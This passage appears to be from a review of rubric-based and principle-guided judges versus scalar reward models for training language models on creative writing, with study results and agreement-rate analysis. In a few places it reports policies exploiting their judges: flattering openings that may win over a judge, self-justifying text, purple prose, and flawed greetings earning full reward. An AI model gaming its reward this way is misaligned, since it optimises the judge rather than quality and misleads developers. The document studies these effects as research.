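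| **Weight earned, out of 3.6** | | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| **Reward** | | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Story A wins narrowly, but the result depends on the weights. If the pitfall had a weight of 1.0, the stories would tie, and with any higher weight story B would win. If all five criteria counted equally, story A would lead by 0.8 to 0.6. The prompt gives no basis for deciding how much a stated moral should lower the score, so whoever sets the weights is making a judgement of taste.

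An empty page would score 0.25 because it states no moral. This is harmless in itself because GRPO uses only differences from the group's average. Subtracting 0.9 for a stated moral, instead of adding 0.9 for its absence, would lower every story's reward by the same 0.25, leaving those differences unchanged.

Those differences can be very small. If the group contained only these two stories, story A would receive +0.014 and story B −0.014. Many versions of GRPO then divide by the group's standard deviation, which would turn these figures into +1 and −1, as if one story were far better than the other. Weng and colleagues switched this division off in their training runs.

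### What rubric rewards achieved in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science rubrics, both using reference answers as a stand-in for expert advice. The rubrics averaged about 7.5 criteria. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the rubric required the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours.

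The researchers tried two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks each criterion separately and the formula above combines the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels, from "essential" to "pitfall", and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The explicit version shows where an answer lost marks, but it requires more checks. Scoring 512,000 answers at 7.5 criteria each would take about 3.8 million checks.

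Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle. In the lighthouse example, by contrast, a judge free to weigh the whole rubric might decide that the stated moral spoils story A, whatever its other merits.

The main comparison was with a judge that scored responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with implicit aggregation scored up to 31% higher in relative terms. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher. The GPQA-Diamond result matters because its questions have correct answers, whereas HealthBench uses the same kind of checklist as the training, with GPT-4o-mini again as the judge. The fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written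 for each prompt. The researchers attributed this to the list missing what particular questions required.

Another experiment separated the effects of the rubric and the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on another 1,000.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
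| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer each added about 8 points on their own, and using both added 12. Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, as long as the model had a reference answer to work from.

Gunjal and colleagues did not test creative writing, but the third row is probably the closest guide for fiction. A developer could show the rubric writer a good human story about a lighthouse, but other stories should not be required to contain the same events. Even the third row may be too optimistic, because a capable model knows many of the facts that a good medical answer must contain, and no similar list of facts exists for a good story.

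The weights did not improve the score. Rubrics without the importance labels scored 38.8%, against 37.2% for the full version. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The researchers suspect that the pitfalls were of little use because predicting a model's likely mistakes takes experience that the rubric-writing model lacked.

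### Learning rubrics from preference labels

A prompted model may write plausible criteria that have little to do with what people prefer. To correct this, several groups have used preference labels to train the model that writes the rubrics, which partly defeats the purpose of avoiding human labels.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, showed a model a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and asked it to write a rubric of criteria that explained the difference. The rubric contained hard rules, which state the prompt's explicit requirements, and principles, which describe broader qualities such as sound reasoning or a coherent style. The same model then judged the pair using the rubric. If it chose the rejected answer, the researchers discarded the rubric.

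They used the surviving examples to fine-tune two copies of Qwen3-8B. One learned to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other learned to compare two answers using that rubric. Together they picked the preferred answer 70% of the time on average across several reward-model tests, compared with 58% for Qwen3-8B prompted to do both jobs without fine-tuning.

The filter checks only the verdict, so a rubric can pass for the wrong reason. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be longer, a principle that requires thorough detail will often pass. Some of the labels in *OpenRubrics* are human judgements, but others come from AI feedback, existing reward models or programs that check whether an answer followed its instructions. Rubrics learned from such data can restate an earlier model's preferences in words.

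Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained the rubric writer and the judge to work together. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts from the same kind of fine-tuning and then alternates between two phases of reinforcement learning:

1. The rubric writer stays fixed while the judge trains. The judge earns a reward for choosing the preferred answer, plus a smaller incentive to address every criterion before giving its verdict.
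2. The judge stays fixed while the rubric writer trains. A rubric earns 1 if it leads the judge to the preferred answer and 0 if it does not.

The judge is trained first because an untrained judge makes many mistakes unrelated to the rubric, and the rubric writer would learn from that noise. Training the rubric writer first lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%.

An example from Rubric-ARM shows how a rubric can help. A user asks whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically. A competing judge preferred an answer that discusses armed conflict and never mentions thumb wars, because it was the more detailed of the two. Rubric-ARM generated a hard rule that the answer must directly address whether a thumb war is violent, and its judge then chose the other answer.

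Differences between stories are usually harder to describe than mistakes of this kind. On WritingPreferenceBench, which covers several genres, Rubric-ARM picked the preferred text 63% of the time and the *OpenRubrics* model 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM to label pairs for training a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This policy scored 39.3 on Creative Writing v3, a fiction test graded by a model. A policy trained with the Rubrics as Rewards method scored 38.8, though that figure came from another study. The half-point gap is little evidence that joint training improved the fiction.

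Rubric-ARM compares answers in pairs. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, adapted the method to score one answer at a time, which suits GRPO but produces many ties. Once a policy has learned to satisfy all five criteria of a rubric, every story it writes scores 1.0 and the policy learns nothing more. In their tests, commercial models that wrote rubrics and compared two answers directly chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 42% when the models scored each answer separately. Ties probably explain much of the drop, since random guessing would get half of the pairs right.

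They solve this by replacing the yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". Suppose two stories both satisfy the criterion that the ending follows from the keeper's character. If the judge assigns "true" a probability of 95% for the first story and 60% for the second, they score 0.90 and 0.20 on that criterion instead of both scoring 1.

On one set of test pairs, this method settled 98 of 140 ties correctly and kept 305 of the 312 verdicts that were already right. Replacing the judge's probabilities with random numbers settled 63 of the ties correctly. On a second set, the method settled 68 of 115 ties correctly and random numbers settled 67, so the judge's confidence does not always help with the close cases it was meant to settle. Policies trained with this system scored 40.5 on Creative Writing v3.

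### What developers have disclosed

According to Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, its 2025 model Kimi K2 acted as its own critic during training for creative writing and other tasks without a checkable answer. The model wrote several answers, then compared them in pairs using three sets of rubrics. The core set favors clear and relevant answers, engaging conversation and an objective tone free of flattery. A second set bans opening with praise for the user or the question and explaining why the answer is a good one, because either habit might win over a judge. Moonshot's staff wrote the third set for particular kinds of instruction.

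Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against its own judgement. It therefore does not apply a formula like the one above, and the published wording does not fully determine the reward. K2 first learned to act as a critic from a mixture of public and in-house preference data, so the method still relies partly on preference labels. During training, Moonshot kept updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgement there would carry over to subjective tasks.

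The core rubrics are better suited to assistant answers than to fiction. They favour short answers free of unnecessary detail, and Moonshot acknowledges that they may reward confidence where doubt would be more appropriate. K2 nevertheless won 85% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-Auto 2.0, which uses a model as judge. That figure reflects all of K2's training, and the contribution of the rubrics is unknown.

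Other companies appear to use similar rewards. Weng and colleagues cite 2026 technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubric-guided and generative rewards have a practical role in large-scale training. Anthropic's Constitutional AI applied written principles only to harmlessness. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents on how their models should behave. These documents show what each company wants, but publishing one does not establish which answers a judge grades against it, how much the grade counts, or whether stories and medical advice go through the same process.

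### What written criteria can and cannot capture

A rubric easily covers features that a reader can point to. It can require a limerick to rhyme in the right places or a eulogy to mention the dead woman's garden, or penalise a stated moral. These checks are useful because a eulogy that leaves out the garden has failed, whatever its style.

Humour and emotional effect are harder to score with a rubric because they depend on how the parts of a text work together. A rubric can require a joke in the last line, but whether the joke is funny depends on its timing and on what the reader expected. A criterion such as "the ending is moving" directs the judge to the ending, but the judge still has to assess the ending as a whole.

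Common advice on writing rubrics discourages vague criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that tells rubric writers to avoid words such as "good" or "nice" and to prefer objective checks with a clear pass or fail. Such checks make verdicts more consistent, but they favour criteria about what a story contains over criteria about its effect. The score bands in *Writer-R1* are a compromise, because they can describe degrees of success rather than only pass or fail.

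A rubric written before a story exists also cannot include the story's best idea, and much of what readers value in fiction is something they didn't know to ask for. Nobody would write the criterion "the final log entry is the taxi" for the lighthouse prompt. *RubricBench* would forbid it anyway, because its rules exclude criteria that depend on a particular answer. That rule is sensible because it keeps the judge from inventing reasons for a choice it has already made.

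Attempts to make rubrics sharper can make them too restrictive. *C2* (2026) trained a rubric writer to produce criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. The researchers inspected 80 of its rubrics and found that 15 imposed too many constraints, compared with 10 of 80 from the untrained model. The difference is small, but an increase is plausible because a narrow criterion separates answers well but also fails good answers that took another approach.

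One argument for explicit criteria is that people can check them. For *R2-Write* (2026), three experts reviewed the rubric scores and reasoning that three models had produced for 50 creative-writing cases, and on average agreed with 89% of these evaluations. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the experts saw the models' reasoning and so were more likely to agree than if they had scored the stories themselves. The review does show that rubrics have a practical advantage over a single overall score such as 7 out of 10, because an expert who disagrees can identify the criterion at fault and rewrite it.

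A survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), holds that breaking quality into criteria is what makes it possible to check answers in areas without verifiable rewards. Experiments that tested the two kinds of judgement separately give a more mixed picture. Weng and colleagues combined a rubric score s_r, an overall mark s_g from a judge that does not see the rubric, and, where the prompt allows it, a score s_c for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Each lies between 0 and 1, and for prompts with checkable requirements the reward is

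R = (s_r + s_c + α · s_g) / (2 + α)

where α sets the influence of the overall mark. Suppose both lighthouse stories keep to the word limit, and the judge gives story A 6 out of 10 and story B 8 out of 10. At α = 1, story A's reward is 0.78 and story B's is 0.84, so the overall mark reverses the rubric's ranking. If α fell below about 0.14, story A would lead again.

The researchers used these scores to rank answers on RewardBench 2, which covers subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. They also used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model and tested its writing on WritingBench, where it had scored 50.4 before training.

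| Scores used | Ranking answers (RewardBench 2) | Writing after training (WritingBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mark only | 80.0 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 84.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall mark and program checks | 85.1 | 59.3 |

The overall mark was better than the rubric for ranking, and combining them helped considerably. When training a writing model, most of the improvement came from the rubric, and adding the overall mark raised the score by only half a point. This is possibly because a rubric gives a weak policy definite things to improve, while the overall marks for its answers may all be similar. But WritingBench also grades answers against criteria written for each prompt, so it may favour a policy trained on rubrics and miss the qualities that an overall mark is supposed to catch.

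Weng and colleagues gradually reduced α during training, reasoning that overall marks help most early and specific criteria matter more as answers improve. They did not test other schedules. For fiction, there is a good argument for increasing α instead, because once every story in a group has the keeper, choice and lamp that the rubric checks for, most of the remaining differences are ones it leaves out.

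Ye and Benton tested more directly how much of a good critic's judgement a written rubric can convey. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert, and Qwen3-8B both wrote and graded the stories. Training directly on the expert's marks raised the stories' scores by 39 points on a 100-point scale. They then measured how much of that gain Qwen3-8B could achieve as the grader when given different kinds of help.

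With only the expert's general grading prompt, the small grader achieved 8% of the gain, or about 3 points. The expert model then studied ten stories, along with its own critiques and the small grader's, and wrote rubrics for the small grader. The researchers generated 20 candidate prompts and combined the three that best matched the expert's marks. This raised the small grader's share of the gain to at most 35%, or about 14 points, and revising the rubrics later in training helped little further. Fine-tuning the small grader on the expert's full critiques achieved 80% to 100% of the gain, depending on the number of critiques.

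Rubrics written for each story prompt produced almost no gain. Showing the grader stories the expert had marked for the same prompt worked much better, at around 35%. The researchers did not optimize the prompts in these runs, which may have lowered both results.

These results suggest that examples can convey some of a critic's taste that a list of criteria leaves out. They do not prove that this taste cannot be put into words, since the fine-tuning critiques were written in words. Qwen3-8B may have been too weak to apply a subtle rubric, and a stronger judge might have applied the same rubric better.

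## Reward model or principle-guided judge: what direct comparisons show

Few researchers have trained the same writing model under both kinds of reward. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, did so for Chinese greetings (short good wishes for occasions such as the Spring Festival, an operation or a friend's new car). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 4,000 user requests, once with a trained reward model and once with a prompted judge. The researchers, most of them at Baidu, concluded that training with the judge produces better writing and needs less human data, which is a broader claim than their results support.

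### Two ways to score a greeting

To train the reward model, the researchers needed preference labels, and they had a group of prompted language models supply them. Each model, or agent, had its own task:

1. The retrieval agent finds similar requests in a store of 23,442 greetings and passes on good examples for comparison.
2. The positive agent lists the merits of a greeting.
3. The negative agent lists its flaws.
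4. The judge agent weighs the two lists and marks the greeting good (1) or bad (0).
5. The reflect agent reviews the verdict and overturns it only for a clear and sufficient reason.

One greeting wished a patient a surgery as gentle and smooth as a spring breeze. The positive agent praised the image as poetic, while the negative agent objected that it made light of a serious operation. Using separate agents makes it harder for the final verdict to rest on only one of these points. From 10,000 requests, the researchers obtained 7,896 pairs, each with a better and a worse greeting. They trained a scalar reward model on 80% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

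The wording of the principle-guided judge's prompt was tuned through a contest between two models. A generator writes bad greetings that are meant to pass as good ones, and a detector tries to catch them. The generator might start by using a slightly outdated phrase, and the detector by checking for sincere feeling instead of polite formulas. The generator has to make its faults subtler when the detector catches a bad greeting, and the detector's criteria change when it misses one. A third model, the reflector, works out why the detector misjudged some labelled greetings and suggests corrections.

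The final prompt contains ten principles, with standards that vary by occasion. A business greeting need only be concise, positive and polite, but a greeting for someone close should include personal details. The last principle is to consider marking down a generic greeting even if it is otherwise good. The judge gives a reward of 1 to an excellent greeting and 0 to anything less.

The researchers tested both scoring systems on 2,000 existing greetings. They treated the 1,000 that users had often clicked on and copied as good, and the 1,000 unpopular ones as bad. The counts below follow from their published precision and recall.

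| Scoring system | Good greetings accepted, out of 1,000 | Bad greetings accepted, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents | 879 | 127 |
| Without the positive agent | 74 | 1 |
| Without the negative agent | 1,000 | 999 |
| Without the judge agent | 915 | 286 |
| Without the reflect agent | 775 | 247 |
| Tuned judge | 977 | 267 |
| Tuned judge, without the reflector | 991 | 456 |

The positive and negative agents matter most. The judge agent rejects nearly everything when it is given only flaws, and accepts everything except one bad greeting when it is given only merits. The full five-agent system was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the tuned judge. These figures are for the agents that labelled the pairs, not the reward model trained on them.

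The tuned judge mostly errs by accepting bad greetings. Its precision was 78.5%, so more than a fifth of the greetings it accepted were bad. During training, a policy can therefore earn the full reward for flawed greetings that the judge misses.

### What the human evaluators found

Twenty-two trained evaluators, who worked separately from the researchers, scored greetings from 1 to 3 on five qualities. Language and creativity each counted for 30% of the total, emotional effect and cultural fit for 15% each, and richness of content for 10%. A greeting counted as "excellent" if its weighted score was at least 2. The last column below shows weighted scores calculated the same way from the average scores that Wei and colleagues report for each quality.

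| Training | Excellent, frequent requests | Excellent, ordinary requests | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% | 2.00 |
| Fine-tuning only | 90.0% | 86.2% | 2.36 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% | 2.42 |
| Fine-tuning, then judge | 93.0% | 90.2% | 2.38 |
| Judge, no fine-tuning | 95.0% | 92.4% | 2.57 |
| Reward model, no fine-tuning | did not converge | did not converge | – |

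"Fine-tuning" here means supervised fine-tuning on greetings, because the starting model could already follow instructions. Frequent requests include New Year greetings, and ordinary ones include good wishes for a new car. For comparison, the much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 93.0% and 85.6%.

The best run with the judge beat the best run with the reward model by 0.4 percentage points on frequent requests and 1.2 on ordinary ones. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which would fit a sample of 500 greetings for each. If so, the judge led by two greetings on frequent requests and six on ordinary ones, which could easily be chance.

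The average scores favor the judge more than the excellence rate does. The judge's best run scored 2.65 for creativity, against 2.42 for the reward model, and 2.61 for richness of content, against 2.38. With 500 greetings from each policy, the gap in creativity is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The excellence rate doesn't reflect this difference because it counts a greeting that scores 2 on every quality the same as one that scores 3.

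But only one of those two policies had been fine-tuned. When both had, the policy trained with the reward model was ahead by 1.6 points on frequent requests and 1.0 on ordinary ones, gaps that could also be due to chance. Even the tuned judge did not accept more greetings from the fine-tuned policy it had helped to train. It accepted 96.0% from each policy for frequent requests, and for ordinary requests it accepted 90.6% from the policy trained with the reward model and 89.0% from its own.

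The judge's advantage thus comes entirely from the run that skipped fine-tuning. One possible reason is that the judge's reward can only be 0 or 1, so GRPO gets no training signal when every greeting in a group receives the same mark. A scalar reward model can still rank greetings that are all good. For frequent requests, the judge accepted 56% of the starting model's greetings and 93% of the fine-tuned model's. If the policy wrote eight greetings per request and each passed independently at these rates, about 1% of groups from the starting model would get identical marks, compared with 54% from the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning may also have made the greetings more alike, leaving fewer differences for either reward to distinguish.

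Because the run failed, nobody knows how well the reward model would have done from the same starting point. The cause may have been that reward models give unreliable scores on unfamiliar text, or the run may only have needed different settings. Using the judge let the researchers skip fine-tuning, which is useful to a developer who has no example greetings to imitate. A developer who has them can get most of the improvement from fine-tuning alone.

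### How much human judgement went into the judge

The claim that the judge depends less on human data also needs qualifying. Wei and colleagues chose their "good" greetings by how often users clicked on and copied them. These clicks and copies are human choices, though not preference labels. Baidu could collect them at little extra cost because it runs a search engine, but a developer without a popular product would have to find another source. Clicks and copies are also a rough guide to quality, since people may copy a greeting because it is short or appeared first.

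The reflector also needed labels. According to Wei and colleagues, these could come from human annotation or from the preference data that the five agents had produced. In the second case, the judge would depend on the pipeline it is supposed to replace. Without the reflector, which relied on these labels, the judge accepted 456 bad greetings out of 1,000 instead of 267.

The reward model didn't use conventional human labels either. One passage in the paper calls its training data "human preference pairs", but according to the data section, the pairs came from the agents. The paper therefore compares two ways of using AI feedback, both shaped by some human choices. The judge's pipeline is simpler, though, once its prompt is ready.

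### Checklists against reward models

The greetings study changed the source of the criteria, the form of the reward and, in the best run, the training stages. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the scorer. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write two answers to each prompt, used a scorer to pick the better one, and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. They repeated this with different scorers.

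The checklists were based on 130,000 prompts from real conversations, which small models answered with varying success. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways an answer could fail and turned them into weighted yes-or-no requirements. The same model scored each answer on each requirement 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the scores were averaged. If a program could check a requirement, such as whether a certain word appears, the program's result counted for half of the score on that requirement.

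Skywork, the strongest of the reward models tested, had 27 billion parameters. The researchers also used the 72-billion-parameter model as a judge, both without a checklist and with four fixed principles: following instructions, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether answers meet stated requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use a model to judge answers to general prompts. The scores below are corrected for style on Arena-Hard and for length on AlpacaEval.

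| Source of preference labels | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.6 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 79.4 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Judge, no checklist | 81.5 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge, four fixed principles | 80.8 | 80.0 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judge, checklist for each prompt | 84.4 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Checklists gave the best results on both tests of following stated requirements, and only checklists improved on the starting model in all four tests. The judge did worse on every test without a checklist, so the written criteria added something beyond the judge's own ability. But the paper's title claims too much for open-ended writing. On AlpacaEval, the reward model raised the score by 5.3 points and the checklists by only 0.9, less than the four fixed principles did. Most requests for a poem or a story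 are closer to AlpacaEval's general prompts than to a list of constraints.

Two examples from the training data help explain the pattern. One user asked for a Spanish translation of a simple greeting. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95 and 0. Another user asked for a sentence containing the word "dense". One answer described a forest so dense that sunlight hardly got through, and another described a forest floor under "a thick, lush layer of dense vegetation". The checklist judge scored both at about 97, while Skywork gave the first 33 and the second 8.

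The researchers attribute the gap between Skywork's scores to oversensitivity to wording, which is a fair criticism for a request this simple. But the second sentence is also more redundant than the first. A good editor would notice that, and such differences matter a great deal in fiction.

Skywork also predicted human preferences more accurately than the checklist judge. On a set of difficult conversation pairs in RewardBench, it picked the better answer 90% of the time, compared with 81% for the checklist judge. But the policy trained with checklists followed instructions better, so a scorer's accuracy was again a poor guide to its value in training.

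Checklists required much more computation. Scoring the answers took about four days on eight H100 GPUs, while training the policy took three hours on the same hardware. Sampling five scores instead of 25 cut the scoring time to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, though results on the harder requirements became less consistent.

### Principles combined with preference labels

Developers can also train a judge on preference labels and have it reason from principles. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this at Alibaba in *Writing-Zero*. Their generative reward model starts from general principles of good writing and adds others that suit the request. It then critiques two answers and gives each a score from 0 to 10. They compared it with a scalar reward model and trained two policies with each, one starting from the pretrained model Qwen3-32B-Base and the other from a model Alibaba had already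 fine-tuned.

The scalar model correctly judged 65% of held-out pairs of creative texts, compared with 58% for the generative model. The scalar model was trained on about 200,000 pairs, including 30,000 writing pairs, and the generative model on a filtered set of about 10,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to judge the same pairs without training for the task, scored 53%, close to chance.

| Starting model and reward | Company's own test | WritingBench |
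|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, scalar | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Pretrained, generative | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned, scalar | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned, generative | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The two tests rank the two rewards differently. The WritingBench score of 8.87 deserves little trust, because the researchers saw the policy that received it start producing gibberish during training. This also makes the other WritingBench scores somewhat less reliable. The company's own test uses another reward model, trained on human judgements of earlier answers to the same test prompts. Jia and colleagues report that this model's scores agree well with people's.

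The researchers also asked people to compare the two fine-tuned policies on 166 prompts. People judged the policy trained with the generative model better on 28, worse on 18 and about the same on 120. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 46 decided cases would occur almost one time in five. The training algorithms also differed. For the generative model, the researchers used a variant of GRPO with a randomly chosen reference answer, as in *Rewarding Creativity*, and discarded groups with lopsided results. This variant may partly explain the better score.

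The gap was largest when training began from the pretrained model, without fine-tuning. Scalar rewards had also failed without fine-tuning in the greetings study, so unlucky settings are a slightly less likely explanation for this result. Fine-tuning probably helps by keeping the policy's answers close to the kind of text that the scalar model scores reliably. Without it, the policy trained on scalar rewards wrote answers 45% longer than the policy trained on generative rewards did, with seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request.

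The Baidu group has since also trained a reward model instead of relying on a prompted judge. For *UniCreative*, it trained a pairwise generative reward model on about 43,000 story comparisons and 6,000 greeting comparisons. Training improved an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy only slightly on greetings, from 94% to 99%. On LitBench, a set of story comparisons that also supplied the training pairs, the model's accuracy rose from 69% to 81%, compared with 73% for a prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues found a smaller advantage for their trained system on WritingPreferenceBench, where a prompted Claude 4 Opus came within about two percentage points of it.

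The contrast suggests that a prompted judge is a better substitute for a reward model when the task is narrow. Ten principles can cover most of what makes a New Year greeting suitable. Stories differ in more ways, and a judge trained on preference labels seems to learn things about them that a prompt leaves out. Neither result shows which reward would better train a model to write stories.

### Making a prompted judge work

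A comparison between reward models and judges also depends on how well the judge is designed. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of using a prompted judge for long-form writing, though it did not test a trained reward model. In its main design, Qwen-Plus, a commercial model, compared each answer with a reference text from a strong language model. The policy received a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

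Reinforcement learning raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench from 83.7 to 87.0 out of 100 when a judge compared each answer with a reference answer, but only to 84.5 when the judge scored each answer on its own. The choice of reference mattered as much. When the researchers always used the best available reference, the score fell to 82.5, below where it started, because the model rarely won and so received little useful feedback. They solved this by starting with a reference the model could match and replacing it with a stronger one after each win.

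The choice of judge made less difference. The average score over three writing tests was 84.5 with Qwen-Plus and 84.3 with DeepSeek-V3. A weak result from a prompted judge may therefore reflect a poor set-up rather than a limit of the approach, which is another reason for caution about studies that test only one set-up.

Lei and colleagues spent about $54 on the judge for each training run, plus $609 on references that they could reuse. With about 400 training steps and 32 answers per step, the judge cost 0.4 cents per comparison. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, report similar costs for a judge that scores stories of up to 4,000 words on 16 qualities and faults. They spent about $60 on the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and $400 on other computing. The run involved roughly 7,700 stories, so judging cost 0.8 cents per story. At these prices, judging for a run that needed 512,000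 scores would cost between $2,000 and $4,000. A scalar reward model can score the same answers for much less, but it needs labels first, and 7,896 human labels at $1 each would cost almost $8,000.

A developer can easily revise a judge, and Rajendhran and colleagues did so when policies trained for the rubric's positive qualities began to write purple prose. They added a penalty for overwrought language, which only partly worked, because human readers still found some of the final model's language too heavy. Two annotators nevertheless preferred its writing to the starting model's, with a win rate of 67.5%. This result shows that a judge can work, but not that it works better than a reward model, because the comparison did not include one.

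### Choosing between them

Existing comparisons do not show that either reward models or principle-guided judges produce better open-ended writing in general, so the choice depends largely on practical differences. A developer with few labels for a new or narrow writing task has good reason to start with a judge, because the first set of criteria will probably need changing. A scalar reward model makes more sense for a developer who already has many preference labels and expects to score millions of answers.

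| | Scalar reward model | Principle-guided judge |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | Thousands of labelled pairs and a separate training run | As little as one prompt; more for tuning the prompt, reference texts or a checklist for each request |
| Cost per score | Very low | About 0.4 cents for Lei and colleagues and 0.8 cents for Rajendhran and colleagues; higher for long checklists with repeated scoring |
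| Ease of changing the criteria | Low: new labels and retraining | High: an edit to the prompt, though the first edit may not be enough |
| Transparency | One number, with no reasons | Readable criteria and often written reasons, which may not be the real cause of the verdict |
| Fineness of signal | A continuous score that can separate two good answers, but also reacts to trivial differences | Coarse for a 0-or-1 verdict; finer with several criteria, averaged scores or comparison with a reference |
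| Dependence on labels | High, whether people or models supply them | Lower, but labelled examples helped Wei and colleagues to correct the judge's errors |

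## How closely automated judgements match human readers of creative writing

Every method described so far relies on a model judging text much as human readers do. Researchers usually measure this by the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which a judge or reward model picks the same text as people did. Published rates for creative writing range from below 50% to above 80%, and much of this variation comes from differences between the tests rather than between the judges.

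### How to read an agreement rate

If each reader independently picks the more popular story in a pair 80% of the time, two readers will both pick it or both pick the other one on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. Even an automated judge that always picked the more popular story would agree with a single reader on only 80% of pairs.

A judge that matches 73% of human labels may be good or poor, depending on whether the labels come from one reader or a majority. If a single reader gives the majority view on 80% of pairs, and a judge does so on a share p, the judge will match that reader on 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) of pairs, assuming the two depart from the majority independently. A 73% match with one reader then implies that the judge gives the majority view on about 88% of pairs.

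| Source of the human label | Score of a judge that always gives the majority view | How often a judge scoring 73% gives the majority view |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80% | 88% |
| Majority of three readers | 90% | 79% |
| Majority of a very large group | 100% | 73% |

An automated judge that agrees with individual readers 73% of the time matches them more often than two readers match each other. If the label is instead the vote of a large crowd, the same agreement rate means the judge gets more than a quarter of the pairs wrong.

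*The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas, provides a real example, though with research reports instead of fiction. GPT-5.5 compared ten pairs of reports, and five experts judged each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. Under the simple model above, experts would agree this often if each sided with the majority 70% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 70%, so GPT-5.5's 68% is close to the maximum. However, with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's score runs from 54% to 80%.

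The choice of pairs also affects measured agreement. Many test sets leave out pairs on which the human raters disagreed or saw little difference, which makes the remaining pairs easier for both automated judges and people.

### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories posted since the start of 2023, with stories averaging 550 words. Another 43,827 pairs of older stories are for training reward models.

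Raw vote counts favour stories posted early, which have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. They also required at least ten votes for each story and a clear lead for the winner. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. These steps made a large difference. A small reward model trained on far more pairs, but without the rule on posting times, levelled off at about 65% on the test. Another, trained without the length correction, reached 70% and strongly preferred the longer story.

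| Judge or reward model | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Best trained reward models, scalar and generative | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained for the task | 73% |
| Generative reward model trained to reason first | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, untrained | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

The best trained scalar model was a version of Llama with only 8 billion parameters, so training on the forum's votes mattered more than size. Because the labels are crowd votes, the 73% is less impressive than it would be against single readers. The untrained judges also benefited from prompt selection, since the researchers tried six prompts and kept the most accurate one for each model family. Three of the six asked which story would get more votes on Reddit, rather than which story the judge thought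 was better.

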